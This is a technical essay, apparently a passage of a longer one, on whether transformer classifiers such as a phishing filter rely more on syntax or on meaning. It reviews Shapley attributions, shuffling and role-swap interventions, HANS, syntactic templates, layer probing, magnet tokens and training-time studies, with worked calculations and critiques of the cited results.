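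A word's Shapley value may not show how deleting the word would change the score. Suppose a filter scores the empty text 0.10, "verify" alone 0.80, "account" alone 0.75, and both words together 0.70. The Shapley values are positive, 0.325 for "verify" and 0.275 for "account", but deleting either word from the full text raises the score. A user who saw only the Shapley values would expect the score to fall.

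These theorems concern what an attribution can guarantee across all models in the class, so they don't show that attributions for trained filters are usually no better than guesses. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and evaluating the model directly. To find out what happens when "verify" is removed from an email, the tester can delete the word and run the filter once.

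The best argument for keeping attribution as a source of hypotheses is that direct evaluation requires the tester to know what to look for. An email of 200 tokens has 19,900 pairs of tokens and far more possible rewordings, too many to try them all. SHAP can shorten the list of candidates to test, and as Mindful Modeler points out, it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. Bastings and colleagues cite precedents from medical imaging, where heatmaps helped reveal that classifiers relied on doctors' marks on the images.

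For this purpose, attributions can sometimes be wrong, as long as they lead to real effects more often than randomly chosen words do. A tester can check this by following up equal numbers of both. The main risk is that a tester who takes every hypothesis from SHAP's rankings may never test a syntactic one, because SHAP never scores a reordered email and so ranks only words, not constructions.

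## Changing the grammar or the meaning and watching the prediction

A tester can check whether a filter responds to word order by rearranging the words of an email and scoring it again. In this kind of experiment, called an intervention, the tester changes one property of a text and compares the classifier's scores before and after. Changing only one property is hard, so the tester keeps the others as steady as possible.

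### Four versions of one text

The simplest design crosses two edits. One replaces the content words and the other scrambles the word order.

| | Content words kept | Content words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| **Order kept** | We suspended your account because the payment failed | We painted your kitchen because the plaster cracked |
| **Order scrambled** | the because account we payment your failed suspended | the because kitchen we plaster your cracked painted |

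The tester builds the top right version by tagging each word's part of speech and replacing every noun, main verb, adjective and adverb with another with the same tag and ending. The new words should be about as common as the old ones and should not predict either label. For the bottom row, the tester applies the same scramble to both texts in the top row. Any one scramble or set of replacements may be unusual, so it is better to make perhaps twenty of each and average the scores.

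Suppose a phishing filter gives the intact text 0.95, the text with new content words 0.55, the scrambled text 0.40, and the text with both edits 0.10. We can treat grammar and meaning as two players and apply the Shapley formula:

grammar: ½ × [(0.55 − 0.10) + (0.95 − 0.40)] = 0.50

meaning: ½ × [(0.40 − 0.10) + (0.95 − 0.55)] = 0.35

The values sum to 0.85, the full rise in predicted probability from 0.10 to 0.95. In log-odds, the values are 2.87 for grammar and 2.27 for meaning, so grammar's is also larger on that scale. This method resembles order-sensitive Shapley values but is coarser, with two players for the whole text instead of two for each word.

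### What the split hides

The "grammar" score can include credit for meaning, because scrambling a sentence also destroys most of its meaning. Suppose another filter responds only to the message. It gives 0.95 to a text that says an account has been suspended, and 0.10 to anything else. The intact text scores 0.95 and the other three versions score 0.10, so grammar and meaning get 0.425 each. Grammar gets half the credit even though this filter uses it only to work out the message.

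The four scores are more informative than the two Shapley values. The first filter gives 0.55 to the sentence about the kitchen and 0.10 to its scrambled version. Neither mentions anything fraudulent, so the difference of 0.45 is hard to explain as a response to a fraudulent message. The filter that responds only to the message gives both versions the same score. The 0.45 still has possible explanations besides grammar, because the frame "We … your … because the …" has some meaning of its own and the filter may give low scores to any garbled text.

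The label "meaning" has a similar problem. Replacing "account" and "payment" removes the sentence's meaning, but it also removes two words the filter may use as lexical cues. The 0.35 could come entirely from those cues.

Edits that leave every version grammatical avoid some of this confusion. *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?* makes four variants of each of 94 sentences about two participants, such as "the lawyer saved the author". *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025), apparently an earlier version of the study, uses the variants to compare the vectors that language models compute, but a tester could compare a classifier's scores instead.

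| Variant | Example | A change in score suggests reliance on |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | the attorney rescued the writer | particular words |
| Passive | the author was saved by the lawyer | the construction |
| Roles swapped | the author saved the lawyer | who did what to whom |
| All three edits | the attorney was rescued by the writer | any of these |

A test of a phishing filter could start with "The bank asked the customer for a code", then swap the bank and the customer in one edit and make the sentence passive in another. If only the swap changes the score, the filter is using syntax to work out meaning, in this case who asked whom. If only the passive changes it, the filter is treating the construction itself as a sign of phishing. If the filter relies on cues such as "code", neither edit should change the score, but replacing those words with synonyms should.

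Many sentences don't allow these edits. "Verify your account" has no second participant to swap, and a swap in "The bank closed the account" produces nonsense. A tester may therefore get a clear result for only a small and unusual part of the email.

### Scoring conflict texts

A set of conflict texts for a phishing filter might be half harmless notes in clumsy English and half password requests in polished English. The tester should first confirm that the filter blocks clumsy password requests and delivers polished harmless notes. If it gets those easy cases wrong, its predictions on the conflict texts are weak evidence of which signal is stronger.

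Suppose the filter's label follows the grammar in 130 of 200 conflict texts. The share is 65%, and the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of

0.65 ± 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200) = 0.65 ± 0.07

or about 58% to 72%. The interval excludes 50%, so an even contest is an unlikely explanation.

This calculation assumes 200 independent texts. If the tester wrote 20 emails and made ten trivial variants of each, and the filter always treated the ten alike, there would be only 20 observations. The interval would widen to about 44% to 86% and no longer exclude 50%.

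The two halves also need separate figures. The 130 might consist of 95 clumsy notes that the filter blocked and 35 polished requests that it delivered. It would then have blocked 160 of the 200 texts, so part of the result could reflect a general tendency to block. A filter that blocks everything follows the grammar in half the texts without using it. If the split were 65 and 65, a general tendency to block would not explain the result.

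It also helps to vary the strength of each signal, for instance by adding one, three and then six grammatical errors to the same note, and report where the label changes. Readers can then see how much the result depends on the tester's choices.

### Checking the edits

An edit meant to destroy a sentence's meaning may fail to do so. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar, 2021) checked nine destructive edits by showing people 100 sentences from each, along with 900 unedited sentences. Three people judged whether each sentence was comprehensible, and the majority decided. By that standard, 94% of the shuffled sentences were incomprehensible, compared with 8% of the unedited ones. For sentences produced by a crude translation system, 80% were incomprehensible, so about a fifth still made sense to readers.

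Light scrambling may leave much of a sentence's meaning intact. *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network* reports brain scans in which sentences with seven swaps of nearby words, such as "their last on they overwhelmed were day farewell by messages and gifts", drew as strong a response from the brain's language regions as normal sentences did. Readers can evidently still make sense of such sentences. So a few local swaps are a poor way to remove meaning, but they might be a reasonable way to damage grammar while keeping most of the meaning.

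The tester also needs to check that each edit preserved what it was meant to preserve. People can judge whether a passive version still reports the same event, and a tagger can confirm that a version with new content words has the same sequence of tags. The tester should also compare token counts, because rare replacement words split into more tokens.

Finally, edits that should make no difference, such as changing "Monday" to "Tuesday" in a sentence about a meeting, provide a baseline. If they change the score by 0.05 on average, then an average change of 0.06 from rewriting sentences in the passive is only weak evidence that the classifier responds to grammar.

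### Shuffled sentences

The best-known evidence against the claim that syntax comes first dates from 2020 to 2022 and mostly concerns BERT and its relatives. The 75% to 90% of correct predictions that survived shuffling in the tests by Pham and colleagues need a baseline, since a classifier that guessed between two labels would keep 50%. Pham and colleagues therefore calculate

sensitivity = (100 − p) / (100 − b)

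where p is the percentage of predictions that stay correct and b is the percentage expected from guessing. A classifier that ignores word order scores 0, and one that a shuffle reduces to guessing scores 1. The grammar task CoLA scored 0.99. The entailment task RTE scored 0.49, so shuffling took its classifiers about halfway to guessing, while the question-answering task QNLI scored only 0.21.

Pham and colleagues also used LIME to measure how shuffling changed each word's importance. On four of the six tasks, average importance per word changed by only 0.008, compared with 0.019 on RTE and 0.036 on CoLA. An attribution method based on masking would thus produce nearly the same explanation for a sentence and its scrambled version. However, they used only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly in all five shuffles, so some of the stability comes from this selection.

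Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, tested classifiers trained on MNLI, where each pair of sentences has one of three labels. They made 100 shuffles of each pair, with no word left in its original position. RoBERTa correctly labelled at least one shuffle for 98.7% of the MNLI pairs. By itself, this shows almost nothing about word order, because a classifier that picked labels at random would get at least one of 100 shuffles right practically every time.

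A more useful figure from the same study is that, among pairs RoBERTa had originally labelled correctly, an average of 70.7% of the shuffles kept the correct label. Pure word counting would give 100% and guessing about 33%, so the sensitivity on the scale above is 0.44. An older network, InferSent, kept 84.2%, so it is closer to a pure word counter than RoBERTa is.

Sinha and colleagues also asked two experts to label 200 shuffled pairs, and the experts got 58% and 38% right. The result supports the view that people find the task hard, but comparing it with RoBERTa's score exaggerates the model's advantage, because the researchers had chosen only pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly.

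Gupta and colleagues reshuffled one text in each example so that no two neighbouring words stayed together. RoBERTa kept between 79% and 88% of its predictions on five datasets covering entailment, paraphrase and sentiment, with corresponding sensitivities of about 0.23 to 0.39. Together, these studies show that word order had some influence on most of these classifiers, but much less than a reader would expect.

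In the same experiment, Gupta and colleagues also replaced half of the tokens with random ones, choosing the half that seemed to matter least to the prediction. This allows a rough comparison between changing the word order and changing the words. The table shows the percentage of predictions that stayed the same.

| Dataset | All words shuffled | Least important half replaced |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (entailment) | 79.4% | 63.0% |
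| SNLI (entailment) | 81.1% | 51.9% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 88.4% | 69.9% |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 80.4% | 56.6% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 84.8% | 78.1% |

Shuffling words and replacing them with random tokens both break the grammar, but only shuffling keeps every word. Replacement changed more predictions on all five datasets, which suggests that these classifiers depended more on the words than on their order. But some of those changes may have happened because the random tokens acted as new cues for the wrong label.

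### What later work added

Related research has tested models pretrained on shuffled text. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) found that these models did surprisingly well after fine-tuning. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) replied that the models had still learned something about natural word order.

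They trained a simple classifier on the models' vectors to tell which of two words came first in an unshuffled sentence. With 10,000 training examples, it was right 80% of the time for a normally trained model, 72% for a model trained on shuffled text, and 50% for a model with no information about position. Some word order survived the shuffling because the words were shuffled before the tokeniser cut them into pieces, which kept each word's pieces together, and because shuffling a short sentence often left some neighbouring words together by chance.

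Ravishankar and colleagues also tested tasks outside GLUE, the collection behind most of the earlier results. Pretraining on shuffled text lowered scores by an average of 3.3 points on GLUE, but by 8.1 points on a group of tasks that depend more on context. One of these tasks is to identify who "he" and "him" are in sentences like "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". The words alone fit Sid and Mark equally well, so the answer depends on who explained the theory to whom. Two of the tasks with the largest drops came from datasets whose creators had filtered out examples with easy cues.

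This reply suggests that the results of Pham, Sinha and Gupta depend heavily on the choice of tasks. It doesn't overturn those results, because the classifiers in those studies had been pretrained on normal text and were given shuffled sentences only afterwards. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) retested the models on word analogies and found that most kinds of shuffling raised or lowered performance only slightly. It lists several explanations, including tasks that don't need word order and shuffles that don't fully destroy it, and notes that these haven't yet been widely validated.

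Training can also reduce the insensitivity to word order. When Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to be uncertain about shuffled text, the share of MNLI pairs with at least one accepted shuffle fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, and accuracy on normal pairs did not fall. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) reports a similar result from training models to label shuffled text as invalid. Transformers can therefore detect bad word order, but ordinary fine-tuning does little to train them to act on it. However, a classifier that rejects shuffled text may still not use word order when it labels normal text.

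### Sentences with reversed roles

Reversing roles is a fairer test than shuffling words, because the edited sentence is still English. In *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) scanned the brains of 30 people while they read 108 sentences. In some pairs of sentences, the nouns swapped roles, as in "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". The researchers measured how similar the sentences in each pair were in brain activity and in the vectors of various language models, then correlated the two sets of similarities.

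The most relevant results come from 918 sentence pairs that share many words. The correlation with the brain data was −0.204 for a model that averages word vectors and so ignores word order, −0.045 on average for five transformers, and 0.070 for a model that stores a separate vector for each role. The negative values arise largely because the models rate sentences with swapped roles as very similar, while the brain responses to them differ.

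All of these correlations are small, and the brain responses are a difficult benchmark, since even similarity ratings from a separate group of 502 people barely correlated with them. When Fodor and colleagues compared the models with those ratings, the averaged word vectors scored 0.437, the transformers 0.661 and the role-based model 0.683. The transformers did nearly as well as the role-based model, although at least one transformer still rated swapped sentences as more alike than people did.

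The study tests representations, not classifiers. Fodor and colleagues point out that transformers may well encode roles, and the similarity ratings they got by asking GPT-4 directly reached 0.838. A reviewer of an earlier version, *When word order matters*, likewise cautions that a poor match with the brain does not necessarily mean that syntactic information is missing. A classifier head could learn to amplify a small difference between two vectors or to ignore a large one. The study makes it plausible that shared words will dominate a classifier's decisions, but testing this would require training one.

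### Word overlap and syntactic heuristics in HANS

People on the other side of the argument often cite HANS, the challenge set on which Lu and Datta tested their BERT models. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published it in 2019 to expose three rules of thumb that a classifier might use instead of working out whether one sentence follows from another. They called all three syntactic heuristics, but some rely on syntax more than others.

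| Heuristic: accept the second sentence if … | Example in which it fails | What the classifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| all its words occur in the first | "The bank paid the customer" / "The customer paid the bank" | the words only |
| it is an unbroken stretch of the first | "The manager near the customer left" / "The customer left" | the words and their order |
| it is a complete phrase or clause of the first | "If the customer paid, the bank made a mistake" / "The customer paid" | the grammatical structure |

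A classifier that uses the word-overlap heuristic ignores syntax, so its mistakes are evidence against the claim that syntax comes first. Mistakes on the last example are ambiguous. The classifier may be accepting any clause that it recognises, which would support the claim. But a complete clause is also an unbroken stretch of text, and all of its words occur in the first sentence, so word overlap alone would produce the same mistake.

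A tester can separate reliance on word overlap from reliance on syntax by scrambling the second sentence. If the classifier still predicts that it follows from the first, word overlap is enough to produce that prediction. Gupta and colleagues ran a version of this test, using the first sentence's words, sorted alphabetically, as the second sentence. RoBERTa predicted that the sorted words followed from the original in 90.5% of MNLI cases and 81.3% of SNLI cases. For classifiers like this one, word overlap could explain many of the errors on HANS, including those in its more syntactic categories, so HANS results are good evidence that classifiers use shortcuts but only weak evidence that those shortcuts are syntactic.

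### Syntactic templates

The strongest evidence that models can rely on form comes from Shaib and colleagues. Their main experiment used 21,606 artificial examples built from Wikipedia facts, such as a place's country or a person's occupation, with a separate template for each subject area. The sentences expressed every fact in neutral terms, such as "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", so that no word would reveal the subject area. The researchers wrote a couple of versions of each template by hand, generated more with Claude Sonnet, and checked the results.

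They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2 on these examples, then asked the models to complete facts using five kinds of prompt. The table gives the accuracy of the instruction-tuned versions. In each cell, the first figure is for prompts based on the subject area's own template, and the second for prompts based on another area's.

| Prompt | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
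| Wording from training | 93% / 42% | 92% / 51% | 94% / 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% / 40% | 91% / 43% | 93% / 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% / 41% | 90% / 49% | 93% / 56% |
| Random words with the same tags | 24% / 25% | 22% / 27% | 13% / 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 53% / 44% | 75% / 63% | 84% / 50% |

The synonym row is the best evidence for reliance on form. Changing the main words while keeping the template had almost no effect, whereas switching to another area's template caused a drop of about 50 points. The drop was no smaller for larger models, but they did better on paraphrases of the familiar template, which suggests that they depended less on its exact form.

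In one wrong answer, a model that had correctly linked Catalonia to Spain completed the sentence with "province" when given a template from another area. It had learned to use the template to select the type of answer.

Relying on the template is a sensible strategy for this dataset. "Catalonia has a fundamental association with" could reasonably end in "Spain", "Barcelona" or "province", and the meaning of the sentence doesn't settle which one is wanted, so the template was the most reliable guide available. The experiment therefore shows that a model will learn to use form when meaning leaves the answer open, but not that it will favor form over meaning when the two conflict.

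The antonym row does little to fill that gap, because the published example changes the meaning less than the word "antonym" suggests. The original sentence reads that two things "have a fundamental association", and the antonym version reads that they "lack a superficial detachment". Lacking a detachment is roughly the same as having an association, so a model that classified by meaning could reasonably give the same prediction for both.

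A familiar sequence of tags was not enough when the words were random. The models may use a template only when the sentence is fluent, or they may have learned a pattern of function words. The synonym example keeps "is … to have a …", but of these words the random version keeps only "to". A prompt such as "is bleakly frozen to have a purple happiness with" would help decide between these explanations, because it keeps the function words and the tags but makes no sense.

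Shaib and colleagues then tested models they had not fine-tuned, using tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instructions for training language models. Two of the tasks involve classification. In Sentiment140, the model labels the sentiment of tweets, and in e-SNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another. When synonyms replaced words in the instruction, OLMo-2-7B labelled 85% of the tweets correctly with familiar templates and 48% with unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o dropped from 69% to 36%, and GPT-4o-mini from 100% to 44%. Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% in both cases.

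These drops are weaker evidence than those in the artificial experiment because the study used the model's own answers to decide which templates were familiar. It counted a template as familiar for an example if the model answered correctly with the original wording, and as unfamiliar if it answered wrongly. The two groups therefore differ in accuracy from the start. Replacing a few words with synonyms barely changes the prompt, so a gap would probably appear whatever caused the original errors.

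According to the study, one sign of reliance on form would be high accuracy on familiar templates even with antonyms or random words. On Sentiment140, OLMo-2-7B scored only 46% with antonyms and 15% with random words, which is closer to the study's description of a model that links particular words to a task. On e-SNLI, GPT-4o was 89% accurate with antonyms or random words but only 44% accurate with synonyms, which is hard to explain on any account.

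Some of the samples may have been very small. GPT-4o-mini's four scores for familiar templates on Sentiment140 are 100%, 50%, 25% and 88%. All four are multiples of one eighth, rounded to the nearest percent, which would be unlikely in a large sample.

Shaib and colleagues could not confirm whether GPT-4o and Llama-4 were trained on FlanV2, and they did not test reasoning models. They also report that a model's reliance on templates can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

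The templates in the sentiment task are in the instruction, such as a question about a tweet's attitude, rather than in the tweet itself. A fine-tuned phishing filter receives no instruction, so the results don't directly test whether it would learn the grammatical habits of phishing emails, though they make it reasonable to suspect that it could.

### How both findings can be true

The shuffling studies and the template study used different training data, which may explain much of their disagreement. In many GLUE tasks, individual words predict the label well, so a classifier can do well without paying much attention to order. Shaib and colleagues removed informative words from their artificial data and gave each subject area its own form. Fine-tuning makes a classifier rely on whatever reduces its error, which was mostly words in the GLUE tasks and form in the artificial data. If this explanation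 is right, there is no general answer to whether transformers put syntax first, because the weight they give it depends largely on which features predict the labels in the training set.

The studies also changed different parts of syntactic form. A classifier can be insensitive to word order and still rely on form, because shuffling keeps every word's ending and mostly keeps its part of speech. For example, a filter that reacts to a large number of imperatives would give a shuffled email about the same score. Some of the same classifiers did respond to local form. Sinha and colleagues found that transformers were more likely to accept a shuffle if each word's new neighbours had the parts of speech that usually surround it, while older networks showed no such tendency.

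Another reason is that word order is often redundant. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) used a language model to guess the most likely order of a set of shuffled words. Giving classifiers the reordered text recovered most or all of the performance lost to shuffling on GLUE. "Suspended", "we", "account" and "your" can form few sensible sentences, so a classifier that still gets the right label may have ignored the order or partly worked it out. Swapping roles can distinguish these possibilities where shuffling can't, because "the bank asked the customer" and "the customer asked the bank" contain the same words and both make sense.

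Before running any interventions, a tester can train one simple classifier on word counts and another on part-of-speech tag sequences, using the filter's own training emails. If the tags predict the labels nearly as well as the words do, perhaps because most of the phishing emails came from a few campaigns with a standard format, the filter could have learned a syntactic shortcut. The most useful conflict texts would then be new messages in the old campaigns' format and the old messages rewritten in other formats. If the tags predict poorly, a large effect of grammar in the four-version test is more likely to come from lost meaning or from the strangeness of scrambled text.

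## Whether syntax comes first across layers or during training

Editing an email and scoring it again shows how much the edit changes the output, but not which layer of the network first registers the edit or when in training the model learned to register it. Testing the layer claim and the training claim therefore requires looking inside the model.

### Probing the layers

A probe has the same form as the classifier head, but its input is a word's vector from a single layer:

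ŷ = softmax(h_l W_l)

Here h_l is the word's vector at layer l, and W_l is the probe's weight matrix. The tester keeps the model's weights fixed, trains one probe per layer for each property, and compares the probes' accuracy on new sentences.

Whether syntax or meaning appears to come first across layers depends partly on how the tester reads the probe results. Suppose the part-of-speech probe reaches 95% at layer 2 and peaks at 96% at layer 7, while the word-sense probe climbs slowly and peaks at 80% at layer 6. Syntax comes first if the tester looks for the earliest strong result, but meaning comes first if the tester compares the layers where the probes peak.

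A probe can also identify parts of speech well from the vectors that enter the first layer, before the network has combined any words, because most English words have a usual part of speech. The meaning of a sentence has to be put together from several words. Some of the gap between syntax and meaning may therefore come from comparing properties of single words with properties of combinations.

The best-known versions of the claim that syntax comes first across layers come from two 2019 papers. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, by Tenney, Das and Pavlick, is named after older language software that analysed grammar first and passed the result to a separate stage for meaning. Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah divided BERT's layers into three groups. *Linguistic Features in German BERT* (Beyer and Frassinelli, 2025) summarises their findings as phrase structure nearest the input, other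 syntactic information in the middle, and semantic information nearest the output.

A 2022 paper by Niu, Lu and Penn challenged this picture. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (Liu, Srinivasan and Penn, 2026), which shares an author with that paper, describes the central objection: a probe is itself a trained model, so a good score may mean that the probe learned the property, not that the layer encoded it. Training the same probe on arbitrary labels helps gauge the problem. If it does nearly as well on those, its score for the real property is weak evidence about the layer.

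The review by Graichen and colleagues supports a weaker version of the 2019 account. The 56 studies behind its finding about the middle layers usually described syntax as stronger there, not as absent elsewhere, which fits a gradual change across layers better than a strict sequence of stages. The review covers only syntactic knowledge, so it can't establish that meaning comes later.

The review also provides evidence for its warning that a model may not use the information a probe recovers. Probes recovered syntactic information in 85% of 147 studies, with little difference between kinds of grammar. The models' behaviour differed more on BLiMP, a benchmark of English sentence pairs in which the model should prefer the grammatical one. Median accuracy was above 85% for every type of agreement but below 75% for several phenomena that involve both syntax and meaning. If a successful probe were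 a good sign that a model uses the information, the probes should have shown a similar difference.

Changing a model's internal values can show whether the model uses the information they encode. Graichen and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers shifted Gemma 2B's internal values for Spanish sentences towards its values for English ones. This flipped the language model's predicted verb between singular and plural. Only 19% of the studies in the review used any such method.

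### Removing syntax and meaning separately

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, intervened on the vectors. They used about 2,000 English sentences of at most ten words. For each one, they collected an English paraphrase, translations into six languages, and "syntax twins", which share its syntactic template but not its meaning. For example, "We can barely see the stars" is a twin of "We must carefully observe the rules".

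Averaging the twins' vectors at a given layer produces a syntactic centroid, S. The twins share a structure and differ in meaning, so the average should keep the structure while the meanings roughly cancel. Averaging the translations produces a semantic centroid in the same way. To remove syntax from a sentence's vector X, the researchers subtract the part of X that points along S:

X′ = X − [(X · S) / |S|²] S

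If X is (3, 4) and S is (2, 0), for example, X′ is (0, 4).

The similarity score is based on whether the twins of a sentence and its nearest neighbour are also close to each other. It is 1 if the nearest neighbours always match and 0 if the two sets are unrelated. The same method, applied to paraphrases, measures similarity of meaning.

In DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, syntax twins scored above 0.7 at every layer when the vectors preserved word order. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and lower again at the last. This fits the claim that syntax is available before meaning, although syntax does not fade once meaning appears. However, the design favours syntax at the start, because twins match tag for tag from the first layer while paraphrases often differ in both words and structure.

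Removing the semantic centroid left syntactic similarity largely intact. Removing the syntactic centroid made paraphrases less similar, especially in the central layers, as one would expect if meaning depends partly on structure. But the result was different in two further tests, one in which a linear classifier had to identify a sentence's tag sequence and one in which the sentence's paraphrase had to be among the three most similar candidates.

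| Removed from each vector | Tag sequence identified | Paraphrase found |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| Its semantic centroid | 85% | 66% |
| Its syntactic centroid | 10% | 90% |
| An unrelated semantic centroid | 85% | 83% |
| An unrelated syntactic centroid | 81% | 85% |

On this measure, removing syntax made paraphrases slightly easier to find. Paraphrases often differ in syntax, so removing it may bring them closer together. Whether meaning depends on syntax in these vectors therefore varies with the measure. Each figure in the table comes from whichever layer gave the best result, so the table doesn't show whether syntax comes first.

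The experiment is good evidence that the two kinds of information are partly separable, but its causal test is limited. After changing vectors, Acevedo and colleagues measured only vectors. They left it to future work to pass the altered vectors through the rest of the network and see whether the generated text changes.

### Magnet tokens

Liu and colleagues study the lengths and directions of token vectors instead of using probes. For each token in a text, they measure how closely every other token's vector matches its direction, then fit a straight line that predicts those vectors' lengths from how closely they match. If vectors that point the same way as "the" tend to be short, "the" is a repelling magnet, and if they tend to be long, it is an attracting one. The magnet's strength is R², the share of the variation in length that the line explains.

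They applied this to 100 paragraphs of about 200 words in five models, including BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. In the early layers, repelling magnets were mostly function words, and the correlation between a token's magnet score and whether it was a content word reached 0.8. The pattern weakened in later layers. It may reflect grammar, but function words are also the most common words in English, so word frequency could explain some of it.

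Liu and colleagues ran the causal test on BERT models fine-tuned for part-of-speech tagging and sentiment classification. They replaced the vectors of strong magnets (R² above 0.5) with zeros, removing repelling magnets in early layers and attracting ones in late layers. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of random tokens. The table gives the remaining accuracy.

| Layer | Sentiment: random tokens | Sentiment: magnets | Tagging: random tokens | Tagging: magnets |
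|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 61% | 74% | 7% |
| 2 | 84% | 81% | 79% | 11% |
| 3 | 90% | 82% | 86% | 43% |
| 10 | 92% | 85% | 95% | 95% |
| 11 | 91% | 76% | 95% | 95% |
| 12 | 90% | 70% | 93% | 90% |

The paper reports that the unmodified models were 91.5% accurate for tagging and 94.9% for sentiment. These figures are probably swapped, since the tagger still scored 94.9% after the researchers zeroed tokens at layer 10.

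Early magnets clearly matter for tagging. The contrast with sentiment is less sharp than it looks, because a two-label classifier still scores about 50% by guessing, while a tagger's accuracy can fall almost to zero. If the unmodified sentiment model scored 91.5%, zeroing the magnets at layer 1 removed about 73% of its advantage over guessing. Layer 2 is better evidence for a division of labour, since removing magnets there ruined tagging but lowered the sentiment model's accuracy by only about 11 points.

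The results for the late layers are harder to interpret. At layers 10 and 11, the tagger scored 94.9% whether the researchers removed magnets or random tokens. The tagger may have had few strong attracting magnets there, so the procedure removed almost nothing. If so, the result doesn't show that late layers are unimportant for grammar.

A third model, fine-tuned to find the answer to a question within a passage, complicates the link between attracting magnets and meaning. In its last layer, the answer's tokens were strongly repelling and most other tokens were attracting, so the polarity of magnets in late layers seems to depend on the task.

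All three models were fine-tuned from the same pretrained BERT, each for one task. The experiment therefore shows which vectors a tagger needs and which ones a sentiment classifier needs. It doesn't compare how heavily a single classifier weights grammar and meaning.

### The order of learning

For the training claim, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (*Sudden Drops in the Loss*, 2023) saved checkpoints while pretraining BERT from three random starting points. They tracked accuracy on BLiMP and syntactic attention structure, which is the tendency of some attention heads (units in each layer that perform self-attention in parallel) to focus on words that are grammatically linked. To measure this structure, they used the attention weights to guess which word each word depends on and compared the guesses with a hand-checked parse.

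Syntactic attention and grammatical accuracy both rose abruptly between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, while the model's prediction error fell steeply. Syntactic attention rose first, and grammatical accuracy improved soon after. This shows that syntactic structure formed inside the model before its grammatical behaviour improved, but since both measures concern syntax, it does not show that the model learned grammar before meaning.

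To find out whether the attention structure caused the later improvement, Chen and colleagues added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

L(x) = L_MLM(x) + λ Σ γ(x_i, x_j)

L_MLM is the usual error in predicting masked words, and γ is the largest attention weight between two grammatically linked words. The sum runs over all linked pairs. A positive λ discourages the model from attending to grammatical neighbours, and a negative λ encourages it. The table shows results after 100,000 steps. The GLUE column gives the average score after fine-tuning on the GLUE tasks.

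| Syntactic attention during pretraining | Prediction error | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing syntactic attention lowered BLiMP accuracy from 0.74 to 0.67, which supports a causal role for it in grammatical ability. The paper calls syntactic attention necessary for that ability, but 0.67 is still well above the 0.50 expected from guessing, and the paper also says that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some grammar. Across ordinary training runs, models with more syntactic attention were not reliably better at grammar.

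In the second row, encouraging syntactic attention left BLiMP accuracy unchanged but lowered the GLUE average by 0.15. More syntactic structure in a pretrained model therefore does not necessarily make it a better classifier. However, this model was also much worse at predicting words, which may explain its poor GLUE score.

Syntax isn't always the first useful thing a model can learn, either. When Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention, the prediction error dropped sharply earlier, at around 6,000 steps. They attribute this drop to a competing strategy that uses the whole text but relies less on position, somewhat like a word-counting model.

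Acevedo and colleagues provide more direct evidence on grammar and meaning. They applied their centroids to checkpoints of the language model Pythia-6.9b and found that the syntactic centroids accounted for up to about half of the vectors' squared length very early in training, while the share for semantic centroids grew later. This favours the claim that syntax comes first during training. However, the syntactic centroids average English sentences and the semantic ones average sentences in other languages, so the early lead could partly reflect a shared language rather than a shared structure.

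All of this happens during pretraining. A phishing filter begins fine-tuning with grammar and word meaning already in its vectors, and then learns which of them predict the label. To study that stage, a tester could save the filter every few hundred steps and run the four-version test on each copy. The order could easily differ from that in pretraining, because an obvious cue word such as "password" may lower the error within the first few batches.

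### Shapley values for attention heads and layers

Shapley values can also divide a model's performance among its internal parts. Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, treat the 144 attention heads of BERT as the players. The payoff V is accuracy at choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair. The value of head h is

φ_h = (1/|Q|) Σ [V(A ∪ {h}) − V(A)]

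where A is a set of other heads that are switched on and the sum runs over |Q| sampled orders. An exact calculation would need 2¹⁴⁴ evaluations. To save computation, Fekete and Bjerva remove heads in random orders, stop each order once fewer than half the heads remain, and stop sampling a head when they are fairly confident of its value's sign. The signs are therefore more trustworthy than the exact ranking.

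They computed a separate set of head values for each of 67 grammatical constructions in BLiMP, then grouped constructions that relied on similar heads. Six of the ten groups in BERT largely matched groups in RoBERTa, and many corresponded to categories that linguists use, such as the rules for "himself" and "herself". They then switched off the ten most valuable heads for one construction and tested the others. In three of the six groups, this hurt performance on constructions in the same group significantly more than on those outside it.

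This is useful evidence that some grammatical abilities depend on particular heads. But switching a head off sets its output to zero, which did not occur in training, so some of the damage may come from giving later layers unfamiliar input. The 67 tasks all concern grammatical acceptability, so there is no semantic task to compare them with.

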